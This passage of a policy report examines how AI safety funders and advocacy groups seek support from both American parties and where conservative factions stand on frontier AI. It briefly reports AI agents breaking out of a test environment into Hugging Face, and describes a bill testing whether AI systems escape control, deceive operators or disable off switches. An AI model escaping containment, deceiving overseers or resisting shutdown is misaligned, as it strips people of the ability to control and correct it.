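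Moskovitz took the complaint about incentives seriously. In an exchange with Habryka about the 2024 withdrawal, Moskovitz accepted Habryka's impression that his decisions were having a chilling effect, and wrote that he hadn't intended this and would try to reduce it. They were discussing his funding decisions in general, so he wasn't admitting to a chilling effect on conservatives in particular.

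The 2025 announcement should make grantees less cautious, but probably not by much. A think tank director can tell from "case by case" that a conservative program is no longer ruled out, but not what kind of program would go too far.

### Coefficient Giving's plans for American AI policy

Since the announcement, Coefficient Giving has worked more on American AI policy and said more about wanting support from both parties. In October 2025, it was hiring one or two policy advisors. The job posting, *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy*, asked for people "from a range of political and professional backgrounds" committed to bipartisan approaches. Advisors who focused on grants would direct $10 million to $30 million in their first year.

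The advertisement also says that the main constraint on expanding this work was staff. Habryka and Muehlhauser had argued about whether money or good projects were scarce, but a shortage of grantmakers could also hold back conservative groups. If grantmakers know mostly people on the left, as Muehlhauser said of the field, they will need more time to judge a conservative founder, and a busy grantmaker may instead choose a group that colleagues can vouch for. Hiring someone who already knows the conservative think tanks might then help conservative groups more than another change in the donor's rules.

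In July 2026, Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney to take over American AI policy from Muehlhauser, who helped recruit him (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan think tank. Before that, he worked at the center-left Progressive Policy Institute and held fellowships at the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center, which both favor free markets. He should find it easy to talk to libertarians and pro-business Republicans, but his résumé suggests no similar ties to religious or populist conservatives.

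Watney's new team has advertised for grantmakers who can build "durable cross-partisan support for AI governance that survives changes in power", and expects them to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. Zachary Atran, a policy advisor who joined a few months earlier, had worked for Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, according to his Coefficient Giving staff profile. There he worked on both a Democratic commission on AI and a bipartisan House task force. His hiring alone is weak evidence of the team's political balance.

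Grants are better evidence of what a funder does than job advertisements, which show what it hopes to do. The two grants to the Foundation for American Innovation came to $976,000, less than a tenth of the minimum that Coefficient Giving expected one new advisor to direct in a year. Coefficient Giving can afford to support several conservative institutions on that scale if it is serious about cross-partisan coalitions. The best test would be to compare its grants to such institutions before and after October 2025 and see which donor paid for each.

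### Separate panels for freedom and fairness

The Survival and Flourishing Fund deals with political differences more openly. Like Coefficient Giving, it recommends grants rather than paying them out itself, and most of its recommendations go to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2024, the fund added a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track to its main grant round. Its *Application Announcement* estimated that the three tracks would distribute $5 million to $15 million that year.

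Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* explains why the fund has separate tracks for fairness and freedom. At any given time, one political side tends to champion certain values more than the other does, so a panel that looks for bipartisan consensus may neglect those values, even if everyone would benefit from them. The fund calls a society fair if morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's chances in life, and free if people can pursue their own goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. It chooses separate evaluators for each track based on their commitment to that track's value. The fund stresses that neither track exists to support left-leaning or right-leaning politics in general.

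The fund's evaluators, called recommenders, estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, then discuss and revise their estimates. Tallinn indicates how much he wants to defer to each recommender. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the money among the recommenders, and Tallinn can make final adjustments. Applicants may flag their application for a particular track, but recommenders from any track can support it.

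An applicant's total is the sum of what each track recommends, plus an amount based on the average across all recommenders, so one track can fund a group that the others reject. In 2025, for example, the Freedom Track recommended $200,000 for AI Safety Camp and the other tracks recommended nothing.

The 2025 round had six recommenders in the main track and three in each of the others. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives these totals:

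| Who recommended the money | Expected | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Average of all recommenders | No estimate | $3.58 million |

The Freedom panel recommended almost eight times as much money as the Fairness panel. This doesn't show that the fund favored freedom, the value associated with the right, because most of the Freedom panel's money didn't go to projects about freedom. Its largest recommendations included $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and $1 million for a research program on intelligent behavior. Applications that flagged only freedom received $1.11 million from all the panels combined, while those that flagged only fairness received $3.6 million. The fund says that the recommenders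 crossed track boundaries so often that the distinction became less meaningful.

The tracks also did little for conservative institutions. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center think tank, received a recommendation of $777,000, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy's two grants together. The main panel recommended $402,000 of this, so a right-of-center group could win support without a track of its own. The Freedom panel recommended $355,000, about 2.5 percent of its total. That small share isn't surprising, since someone can care deeply about freedom from arbitrary power without being a conservative, and many conservatives care at least as much about family, faith or national strength.

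This design helps applicants mainly because they can read the rules. A group that worries about government surveillance knows that the fund has set aside money and evaluators for its concerns, so it doesn't have to guess what will offend the donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it has kept the arrangement for 2026, with a main track of $10 million to $20 million that is larger than either special track.

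All the tracks still depend on Tallinn, however. The fund tries to make its grantees less dependent on him through matching pledges, which pay out only if a group raises money from other donors. These pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million it recommended in 2025. For a think tank like the one in the earlier example, an incentive to find more donors may help more than a special track, because a group with more donors has less to lose by upsetting any one of them.

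### Would more groups help to spend the new AI money?

Employees of AI companies may soon have far more to give away than Tallinn does. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth of that each year would amount to roughly $40 billion, though only part of it would go to AI safety and even less to politics. Smith expects Coefficient Giving, which is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, to be one of the two main channels for the new money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told him that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has basically no idea how much money will come, because the donors are many separate individuals.

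Leicht argues in *The Flood*, a 2026 essay on AI politics, that Washington isn't ready for this money. He thinks political donations could help presidential candidates in both parties talk sensibly about AI safety and help a divided Congress act. But a donor who wants to influence policy needs advocacy groups with experienced political staff, good contacts in Congress and a reputable super PAC, and only a handful of safety groups have these. When Anthropic chose Public First for its large gifts, it had few established alternatives. Money makes the leading groups more influential, which helps them raise more. New donors would then have to either give heavily to these few groups and risk a political backlash, or keep their money.

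Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would turn the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and strengthen the government's center for testing AI. In return, it would override many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected with Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan.

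Leicht thinks the leading groups have made two bets. They expect to get a better deal if they wait, and they have joined a broad alliance against preemption, which includes labor unions, child safety groups and populists from both parties. Most of these allies would never trade state laws for rules on frontier AI. Leicht calls both bets reasonable, and admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. He worries about the lesson for other politicians, who have now seen what happens to someone who proposes a compromise. He wants donors to fund a range of groups with different positions and allies, so that the field doesn't depend on one strategy.

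Funding several groups protects donors only if the groups don't all fail for the same reason. If five groups all rely on Democratic contacts, a Republican victory hurts all of them. Donors who fund one group that Democrats trust and another that Republicans trust will have a grantee that can get a hearing whoever wins the next election. Leicht's case is therefore strongest for groups that can reach politicians whom nobody in AI safety reaches now.

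Leicht wants groups in Washington to represent the beliefs of donors and experts more faithfully, but this could easily produce variety on policy without partisan balance. When Anthropic employees gave to one side, they gave almost entirely to Democrats. Groups that faithfully represented these donors might differ about preemption and still nearly all lean left. For more balance, donors would have to fund people they disagree with on most other issues. Some may be willing, since most of the employees' money went to committees meant to support both parties.

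The shortage of people is a more immediate problem. Muehlhauser's team said it had money for right-of-center groups but couldn't find enough good ones. More money could make the shortage worse if ten new groups compete for the same few Republican staffers who understand AI. Leicht wants donors to start early, which would help because they could pay to train people before they need a finished organization. More groups also wouldn't hide where the money came from, so opponents who distrust one advocacy group because AI company employees fund it will probably distrust ten.

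The hardest question arises when the groups disagree about a bill. Leicht would welcome a safety group that supported a compromise like Trahan and Obernolte's, because it would give politicians room to negotiate. But waiting for a better deal works only if the safety side stays united. A legislator who wants to override state laws needs just one respected safety group to endorse the bill, and can then call the others unreasonable. Paying for a group that supports compromise would therefore weaken the strategy of waiting as well as insure against its failure. Donors who think the leading groups are right to wait have a good reason not to fund one, though they could still pay for conservative groups that oppose the compromise.

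## How do policy groups try to work with both parties?

To win allies in both parties, some policy groups recruit leaders from each party, some run separate campaigns for the left and the right, and some put conservatives in charge. Others lend staff to lawmakers of both parties or collect signatures from across the political spectrum. These methods have brought the groups Republican contacts but haven't persuaded their opponents, who complain more about money and influence than about party. Advocates disagree about whether to talk only about severe risks or also about jobs, children and surveillance.

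### Leaders from both parties

The simplest method is to have a politician from each party lead the group. Former representatives Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First Action, a nonprofit backed by Anthropic. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* describes it as a counterweight to Leading the Future. Public First supports state and local AI laws and opposes federal attempts to freeze them without adequate federal safeguards.

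A Republican founder can call former colleagues and probably knows which arguments will put them off. But a group needs only two people to have bipartisan leadership, and those two may have little effect on who else it hires. A founder's party also won't win over officials who oppose the group's position. The Trump administration wanted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, so its officials had reason to oppose Public First no matter who ran it.

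### Separate coalitions for left and right

Humans First, a grassroots group, tried to keep the left and the right in one organization. Two staff members of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, incorporated it in January 2026, and it launched in March as a nonpartisan group with a coalition for each side. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had helped organize events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led the left coalition. Amy Kremer, who led the right coalition, had been an early organizer of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, and had helped organize the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol.

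NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes an early event in a Manhattan church, where about 75 people, from Trump supporters to progressive environmentalists, discussed their worries about AI. The group's main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from large AI companies and their investors.

The arrangement lasted about a month. In April, Humans First became a purely conservative group with Kremer as chair, and the left coalition began forming its own organization. In Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Kremer says they split because her supporters and McCoy's disagree about Trump and Harris, and people in a movement won't follow leaders they don't trust. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, also attributes a significant part of the split to attacks from conservatives close to the president.

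Transformer suspects that the split changed little in how the two halves operate. It did change what each can offer its supporters, because a conservative who looks up Humans First no longer finds a Harris organizer among its leaders. The conservative group has grown faster. It quickly hired six advisers and staff, many from Trump's campaigns or the movement around him, while McCoy left before the new left-wing group had an executive director. If only the conservative group survives, the transpartisan project will have produced an ordinary conservative group.

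### Groups run by conservatives

Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, is a former Tea Party organizer and has worked for political campaigns and super PACs. When the Center for AI Safety was looking for someone to lead the right-wing half of Humans First, its staff asked him and others for ideas, and he recommended Kremer.

His recommendation shows how one well-connected conservative can ease the shortage of people that Muehlhauser described. An AI researcher in San Francisco would probably not have known whom to ask, or how to tell a good organizer from someone who was merely famous. Kremer says she hadn't heard of effective altruism until a few months before Transformer interviewed her.

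But conservatives don't all trust the same people. Kremer promoted the false theory that Barack Obama was born abroad and denied that Trump lost the 2020 election. Steinhauser chose her for her skill at gathering large crowds, and her loyalty to Trump is hard to question. Some free-market conservatives, however, regard her and Humans First as radical. A group that wants to reach both populists and business-minded Republicans may need more than one conservative messenger.

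### Fellows in both parties' offices

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, pays experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies to work in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks for up to two years. It has more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay people who work in government this way, so a lawmaker can get a technical adviser without using the office's budget.

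Horizon's placement counts are the best available data on balance between the parties. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports, without giving a source, that nine fellows have worked in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Fifteen coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about 60 percent of the time, so the counts are consistent with a program that favors neither party. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, has also taken Horizon fellows.

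In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Horizon fellows were working for the Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal and the Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Heinrich, Rounds and Young were the three senators who worked most closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation.

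These figures describe the hosts' politics, but the fellows' own views are harder to check. Horizon says that its fellows span the ideological spectrum, that it takes no policy positions, and that the host decides what a fellow works on. Someone close to the institute told the Examiner that some fellows are skeptical of effective altruism or of export controls on AI chips, and some have published essays against burdensome AI regulation.

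The fellowship welcomed people from both parties, but its early recruitment suggests that it was not equally open to all views on AI. An Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022 said the program valued "ideological diversity", but also that it would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. Horizon later told Politico that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and the old wording no longer appeared on its page about the program.

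### Joint statements

The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 comes closest to the strict meaning of transpartisan. Its drafters included faith groups, conservative media figures, labor unions and progressive organizations, according to Hardin's (2026) announcement for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. They wrote it in several in-person workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The declaration has 34 principles under five themes, including human control of AI, limits on the concentration of power, and corporate accountability, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

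Attack of the Fanboy, a news site, names seven of the signatories. They include the populist broadcaster and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative host Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the teachers' union president Randi Weingarten and Susan Rice, a national security adviser under Obama.

Signing a declaration like this is a smaller commitment than supporting a law. Bannon and Weingarten can both demand corporate accountability without agreeing on who should enforce it, and none of the seven serves in Congress, where they would have to vote on a bill. Still, the workshops required people with opposing politics to agree on a text.

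### One issue or many?

A group with balanced leaders still has to decide which issues to talk about. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay posted on LessWrong, argues that advocates should stick to severe AI risk. Its example is an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth and keeps posting about zoning reform between television appearances. Even if she is right about zoning, people will start to wonder whether she believes in the asteroid.

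The essay tells advocates to give up "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration, feminism or the Middle East, but not politics altogether, since export controls, treaties and limits on computing power are all political. It says organizations should take positions only on AI safety and base any candidate endorsements solely on that issue, though a charity could not endorse candidates at all. It also says people in public roles should keep their other causes to themselves, and the movement should cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

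The best argument for not commenting publicly on unrelated partisan issues is that advocates share a reputation. If a researcher posts about abortion, a Republican aide who sees it may become less willing to meet with the next AI safety group that asks. The researcher gets the satisfaction of speaking out, but most of the harm falls on colleagues, so people who consider only their own interests will post too much.

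The main weakness is that advocates don't control how opponents label them. The essay uses climate change as its example and says fossil fuel interests spent decades portraying it as a left-wing cause. It also says that calls to regulate technology companies already sound left-wing. If so, a movement that never mentioned abortion could still sound left-wing to a Republican. The essay offers no evidence on how much climate activists' opinions about other subjects contributed to polarization, so it is hard to judge how much staying silent on those subjects would help. One reader thought the comparison was too simple and pointed out that prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, are split almost evenly on climate action.

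Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* takes the opposite view, arguing that the movement is too small and insular to defeat the industry by itself. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple hundred people, mostly men. In a 2025 poll the article cites, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. The article therefore recommends that advocates campaign on what already worries people, such as jobs, children, surveillance and data centers.

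McCoy, who still led the left coalition of Humans First at the time, calls these concerns "symptoms" of the same problem, which is that a few executives and investors have enormous power and nothing restrains them. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, calls them "side roads" to his main concern. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder new to the field, adds that an organized public may be needed to keep safeguards in place after they become law.

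Their best argument is about power in Congress. Lawmakers will act on AI sooner or later, and McCoy expects organized groups of constituents to shape what they do. A senator who gets a thousand calls about chatbots and children has a reason to write a bill. A safety group that helped organize those calls has a better chance of getting a clause about dangerous models into the bill than a group that only sent a white paper.

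The main weakness is that the clause may be the first thing cut. Leicht warns that AI safety could become an "omnicause" that addresses everyone's concerns and neglects its own. If Congress offers a child safety law that doesn't mention frontier models, most of the coalition may accept it and stop calling lawmakers. Leicht also thinks popular demands, such as a moratorium on data centers, don't necessarily make good policy. In his view, the movement's strongest assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run popular campaign could damage both.

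A wider movement is also harder to control. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying people should respond to the AI race by burning down the labs. He said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

Broadening the message doesn't necessarily push a group to the left, because each new subject attracts and repels different people. Child safety appeals to many conservatives but can alienate progressives. Spitfire News criticized a Humans First organizer for praising the AI framework of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. The outlet says Blackburn has strongly implied that another of her bills, the Kids Online Safety Act, is meant to keep children away from information about LGBTQ people. A campaign about inequality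 would probably attract progressives but risk alienating conservatives. Advocates who want support from both parties would do better to choose their extra subjects one at a time than to take on every popular one.

Think tanks could also keep to severe risks while other groups campaign on jobs and data centers. This works only if audiences treat the groups as separate. Humans First co-hosted a protest against a data center in New Jersey in the summer of 2026. More than 30 people of mixed politics joined, and those Transformer interviewed knew little about the group except its name. But critics in Washington had already traced the group to the Center for AI Safety and its donors. Splitting the messages may therefore work better with voters than with the officials the think tanks need to persuade.

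### Do opponents believe that the groups are nonpartisan?

Opponents' main accusations would often apply even to a group with perfect balance between the parties. Politico's 2023 article on Horizon, for example, reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022, set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows, and also paid for AI research at several think tanks. Critics told Politico that this network was drawing attention away from existing harms, such as biased algorithms, and toward rules that might protect the leading AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on the company's board.

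These critics were not alleging favoritism toward Democrats. Some of the harshest were academics from the AI ethics side, including Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said it was a conflict of interest for fellows to work on issues in which their funder had a stake. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman, wanted full disclosure of who was behind the fellows.

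Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies and Horizon operated independently of Open Philanthropy. He didn't answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that its funders or grantees were motivated by profit, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy.

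Other outlets then retold the story. Fortune (2023) described the influence as covert. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, called Open Philanthropy "left-wing", which turned a complaint about a billionaire's influence into one about his politics.

Placing fellows with Republicans is a good answer to a charge of partisanship, but it strengthens a charge of influence because the donor's money reaches more offices. The Washington Examiner treats a Republican placement as part of the donor's reach. It notes that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office didn't say whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

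Having more donors would better answer the charge of influence. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* compiled tax filings showing that Horizon received $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave the most, $11.8 million, or 39 percent. Most of the money therefore came from other grantmakers, but the $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation came through a fund that passes on other people's gifts, so the filings don't identify the original donors.

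In November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to the Justice Department about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, 2024). Cruz argued that the Centre had lobbied American officials without registering under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign interests to disclose it. He also wrote that the Centre "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy". A spokesperson told FedScoop that the Centre was strictly independent and would cooperate with the authorities if required (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*).

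Cruz had little evidence for the political charge. He pointed out that the Centre listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI, and assumed that it wanted regulation to reduce inequality. This supports the single-issue side, since two ordinary economic concerns were enough for him to label the Centre left-wing. But Cruz also attacked the Centre's conference on safety frameworks for frontier AI, so keeping strictly to safety would not have prevented his letter.

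In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when a company gets regulation to serve its own interests, often at its competitors' expense. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state laws that he said was hurting startups.

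Anthropic responded partly as if Sacks had questioned its loyalty to the administration. Its co-founder Jack Clark called the attack perplexing and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected "inaccurate claims" about the company's positions and praised Vice President JD Vance's comments on AI. The quarrel was partly partisan, since Sacks also accused Anthropic of presenting itself as a foe of the administration, and Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord".

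Agreeing with Vance doesn't rebut a charge of regulatory capture, though. A better response would show which companies the rules burden. Levine had argued in 2023 that rules for the most capable models burden rich companies and spare startups, which build less dangerous systems. Venkatasubramanian thought that any limit on who may work on risky AI would favor today's leading companies. Levine's argument fits a transparency law like SB 53, which also binds Anthropic, while Venkatasubramanian's is stronger against a licensing system, which could keep new companies out. A Biden adviser and a Trump adviser both suspected the safety side of helping incumbents, which suggests that better partisan balance wouldn't remove the suspicion.

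Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, made the clearest accusation of partisanship. According to Nolan, he argued that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and were angry about losing influence. The surveys and donations described earlier make the claim about siding with the left hard to rebut. Policy groups can't answer it by listing their Republican contacts, because it was partly about the politics of the people involved.

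Humans First went further and became conservative, and its opponents called it astroturf, meaning a campaign that professionals disguise as a popular movement. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* claimed that the group's Instagram account had once shown almost only staff of groups aligned with effective altruism. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer, called Humans First a front to make AI safety acceptable to the right, and Sacks shared his essay. Joe Allen, a former contributor to Bannon's show who helped create the group, denied that anyone had recruited him as a stooge. The Center for AI Safety said that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better.

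The critics were right about where the group came from. One of its organizers confirmed that the center had incubated it and given it a loan, and Open Philanthropy had given the center more than $10.5 million between late 2022 and early 2024. But the protesters in New Jersey had opposed the data center before Humans First got involved, and they disagreed with one another about party politics.

Becoming openly conservative did not quiet the critics, and according to Transformer it may even have provoked them. Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille. People whose employers or investments benefit from light regulation have reason to attack any group that wants more regulation, whatever its politics, so their criticism is weak evidence that the methods fail. Better evidence would come from Republican lawmakers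 with no stake in the industry, but nobody has published a study of whether bipartisan leadership or a Horizon fellow makes them trust AI safety groups more.

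## Where do American conservatives stand on frontier AI risk?

American conservatives disagree about frontier AI. Some want the federal government to stop states from regulating it, while others want developers to submit their models for federal testing before release. President Trump has mostly sided with the opponents of regulation. But in September 2026, two weeks after dismissing the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax, he signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology executives.

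### Maps of the right

Only two of Gage's six camps, the Tech Right and the MAGA Populists, clearly belong to the right. The MAGA Populists are Trump supporters who worry about large technology companies and have turned against data centers. Her Pragmatists, who shape the text of bills, could come from either party.

Gage runs the Higher Ground Institute, which probably has Democratic ties. It shares its name with a group that advises campaigns on technology and, according to Higher Ground Labs' *Key Takeaways*, was at the 2024 Democratic National Convention. The shared name doesn't prove a link, but her map is not the right's own account of itself.

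Conservatives who write about the split describe it similarly. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes populists who see far more danger than opportunity in rapid AI development. Founding Fuel's *Who Will Win the MAGA Crown?* adds a faction between the enthusiasts and the skeptics. This faction is centered on Vice President JD Vance, who wants America to lead in AI but attaches conditions.

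These maps sort people mainly by their attitude toward the technology industry, so a pastor, a defense hawk and a free-market economist have no obvious place on them. Dividing the right into five groups includes all three, though the groups overlap somewhat. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, for example, is a populist who often makes national security arguments.

### The tech right

The tech right wants one light federal law in place of state rules, which it thinks slow American companies down and help China. Its best-known spokesmen are Marc Andreessen and David Sacks.

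Other conservatives distrust tech investors such as Andreessen partly because they worry about harm to children. The conservative Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* reports that Andreessen was a major backer of Character.AI, a chatbot company that several families have sued over their teenagers' suicides. It also notes that Leading the Future, the super PAC his firm backs, ran advertisements in Texas, where one state law protects minors from online content that glorifies suicide. This doesn't show that the super PAC opposed that law, but it helps populists portray light regulation as indifference to families.

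Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser to co-chair a presidential science council, responded unexpectedly in September 2026, telling the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) treats this as support for a slowdown. The remark could also be a taunt, since a company that really wanted to slow down could do so at once.

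Sacks left the decision to the companies. Safety advocates can welcome a voluntary slowdown, but they want binding rules because a company that slows down alone mainly gives its rivals the lead. The tech right disagrees with them about the need for such rules.

### Populist conservatives

Populist conservatives fear that AI will replace American workers, rebuild the economy around a few companies and give a small elite enormous power. They also worry about children and local communities. Hawley has said that AI, on its current course, entrenches the power of the people who already have the most. The Daily Signal reports that Steve Bannon thinks Trump's AI policy is weakening the president's support among young Americans who worry about jobs.

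Conservatives' legislative demands on AI are less consistent than their fears about it. The American Conservative says their proposals are sometimes vague, particularly on labor, where protecting jobs raises uncomfortable questions for Republicans. But it says they usually want specific limits, such as those on minors' use of chatbots or data center construction.

Hawley has gone much further. In September 2025, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing program within 90 days of enactment. The program would cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which limits it to the most expensive models.

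Developers of these systems would have to take part and, on request, give the department their code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). Nobody could release a covered system without meeting these duties, and the fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

The department's testers would estimate how likely each system is to escape control, deceive its operators, threaten critical infrastructure or become a weapon for a foreign enemy. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and it would update the plan every year. It would also prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

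The bill is weaker than it sounds, because developers must take part in the tests but don't have to pass them. A company whose model deceived the testers could still release it if the company had supplied everything the department asked for. The ban is also limited to systems that leave the developer's custody. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. The ban would not have stopped OpenAI from running those agents internally, although federal tests might have revealed the danger earlier.

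The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which could mean an agent that disables its own off switch or a writing assistant that ignores a word limit. Unless the testers separated the two, harmless mistakes would far outnumber serious failures in the data that Congress received. The list of harmful incidents includes a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets", which reflects populist priorities more than those of AI safety researchers. Hawley's office named labor protections alongside national security and civil liberties in a press release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025).

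The bill has made little progress. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows no action after the day it was introduced. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a science policy tracker entry, lists Blumenthal as the only co-sponsor, so no other Republican had joined Hawley. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January 2027, it will expire and have to be reintroduced.

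Hawley also wants to make developers pay for damage. At a hearing he chaired on September 30, 2026, he argued that AI companies should face the same product liability as other manufacturers. This puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026). He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed a bill that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

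Safety advocates could support most of this program, but they would find it harder to agree with populists on other issues, such as immigration. Bannon signed an international appeal to pause developing superintelligent AI, but Founding Fuel reports that his wing of the movement also strongly opposes visas for skilled foreigners, which many AI research groups depend on for staff.

Federal preemption of state AI laws could divide them too, if safety advocates accepted it in exchange for federal testing. According to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Hawley was among the first to attack the plan when Republicans in Congress tried to freeze state AI laws in 2025. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, sent congressional leaders a letter co-signed by 16 other governors. They endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to give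 up their states' power to protect citizens.

Populists have less influence on the president than their fame suggests. Humans First, the conservative group that Amy Kremer chairs, says it represents Trump's base. But a source familiar with the administration told Axios, in *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), that nobody in the group had any access to or influence in the White House.

### Religious conservatives

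It is hard to find a frontier AI policy that belongs to religious conservatives alone. Patheos' *AI as Political Issue*, a post on a religion website, says that cultural conservatives object to treating machines as human and fear for education, families and mental health. The opponents of AI it names are politicians and activists, including Hawley, Bannon and Florida governor Ron DeSantis. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, made a similarly populist complaint in Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, saying that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because Sacks, then the president's main adviser on it, represented Big Tech.

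Religious conservatives and alignment researchers can mean different things when they call an AI dangerous. Suppose a company builds a chatbot that reliably does what its makers and users want, and a lonely teenager starts to treat it as his closest friend. An alignment researcher might count the system as a technical success, while a pastor might think its obedience makes it worse, because the boy will never have to learn to live with people who disagree with him. Better control over AI would not address the pastor's objection.

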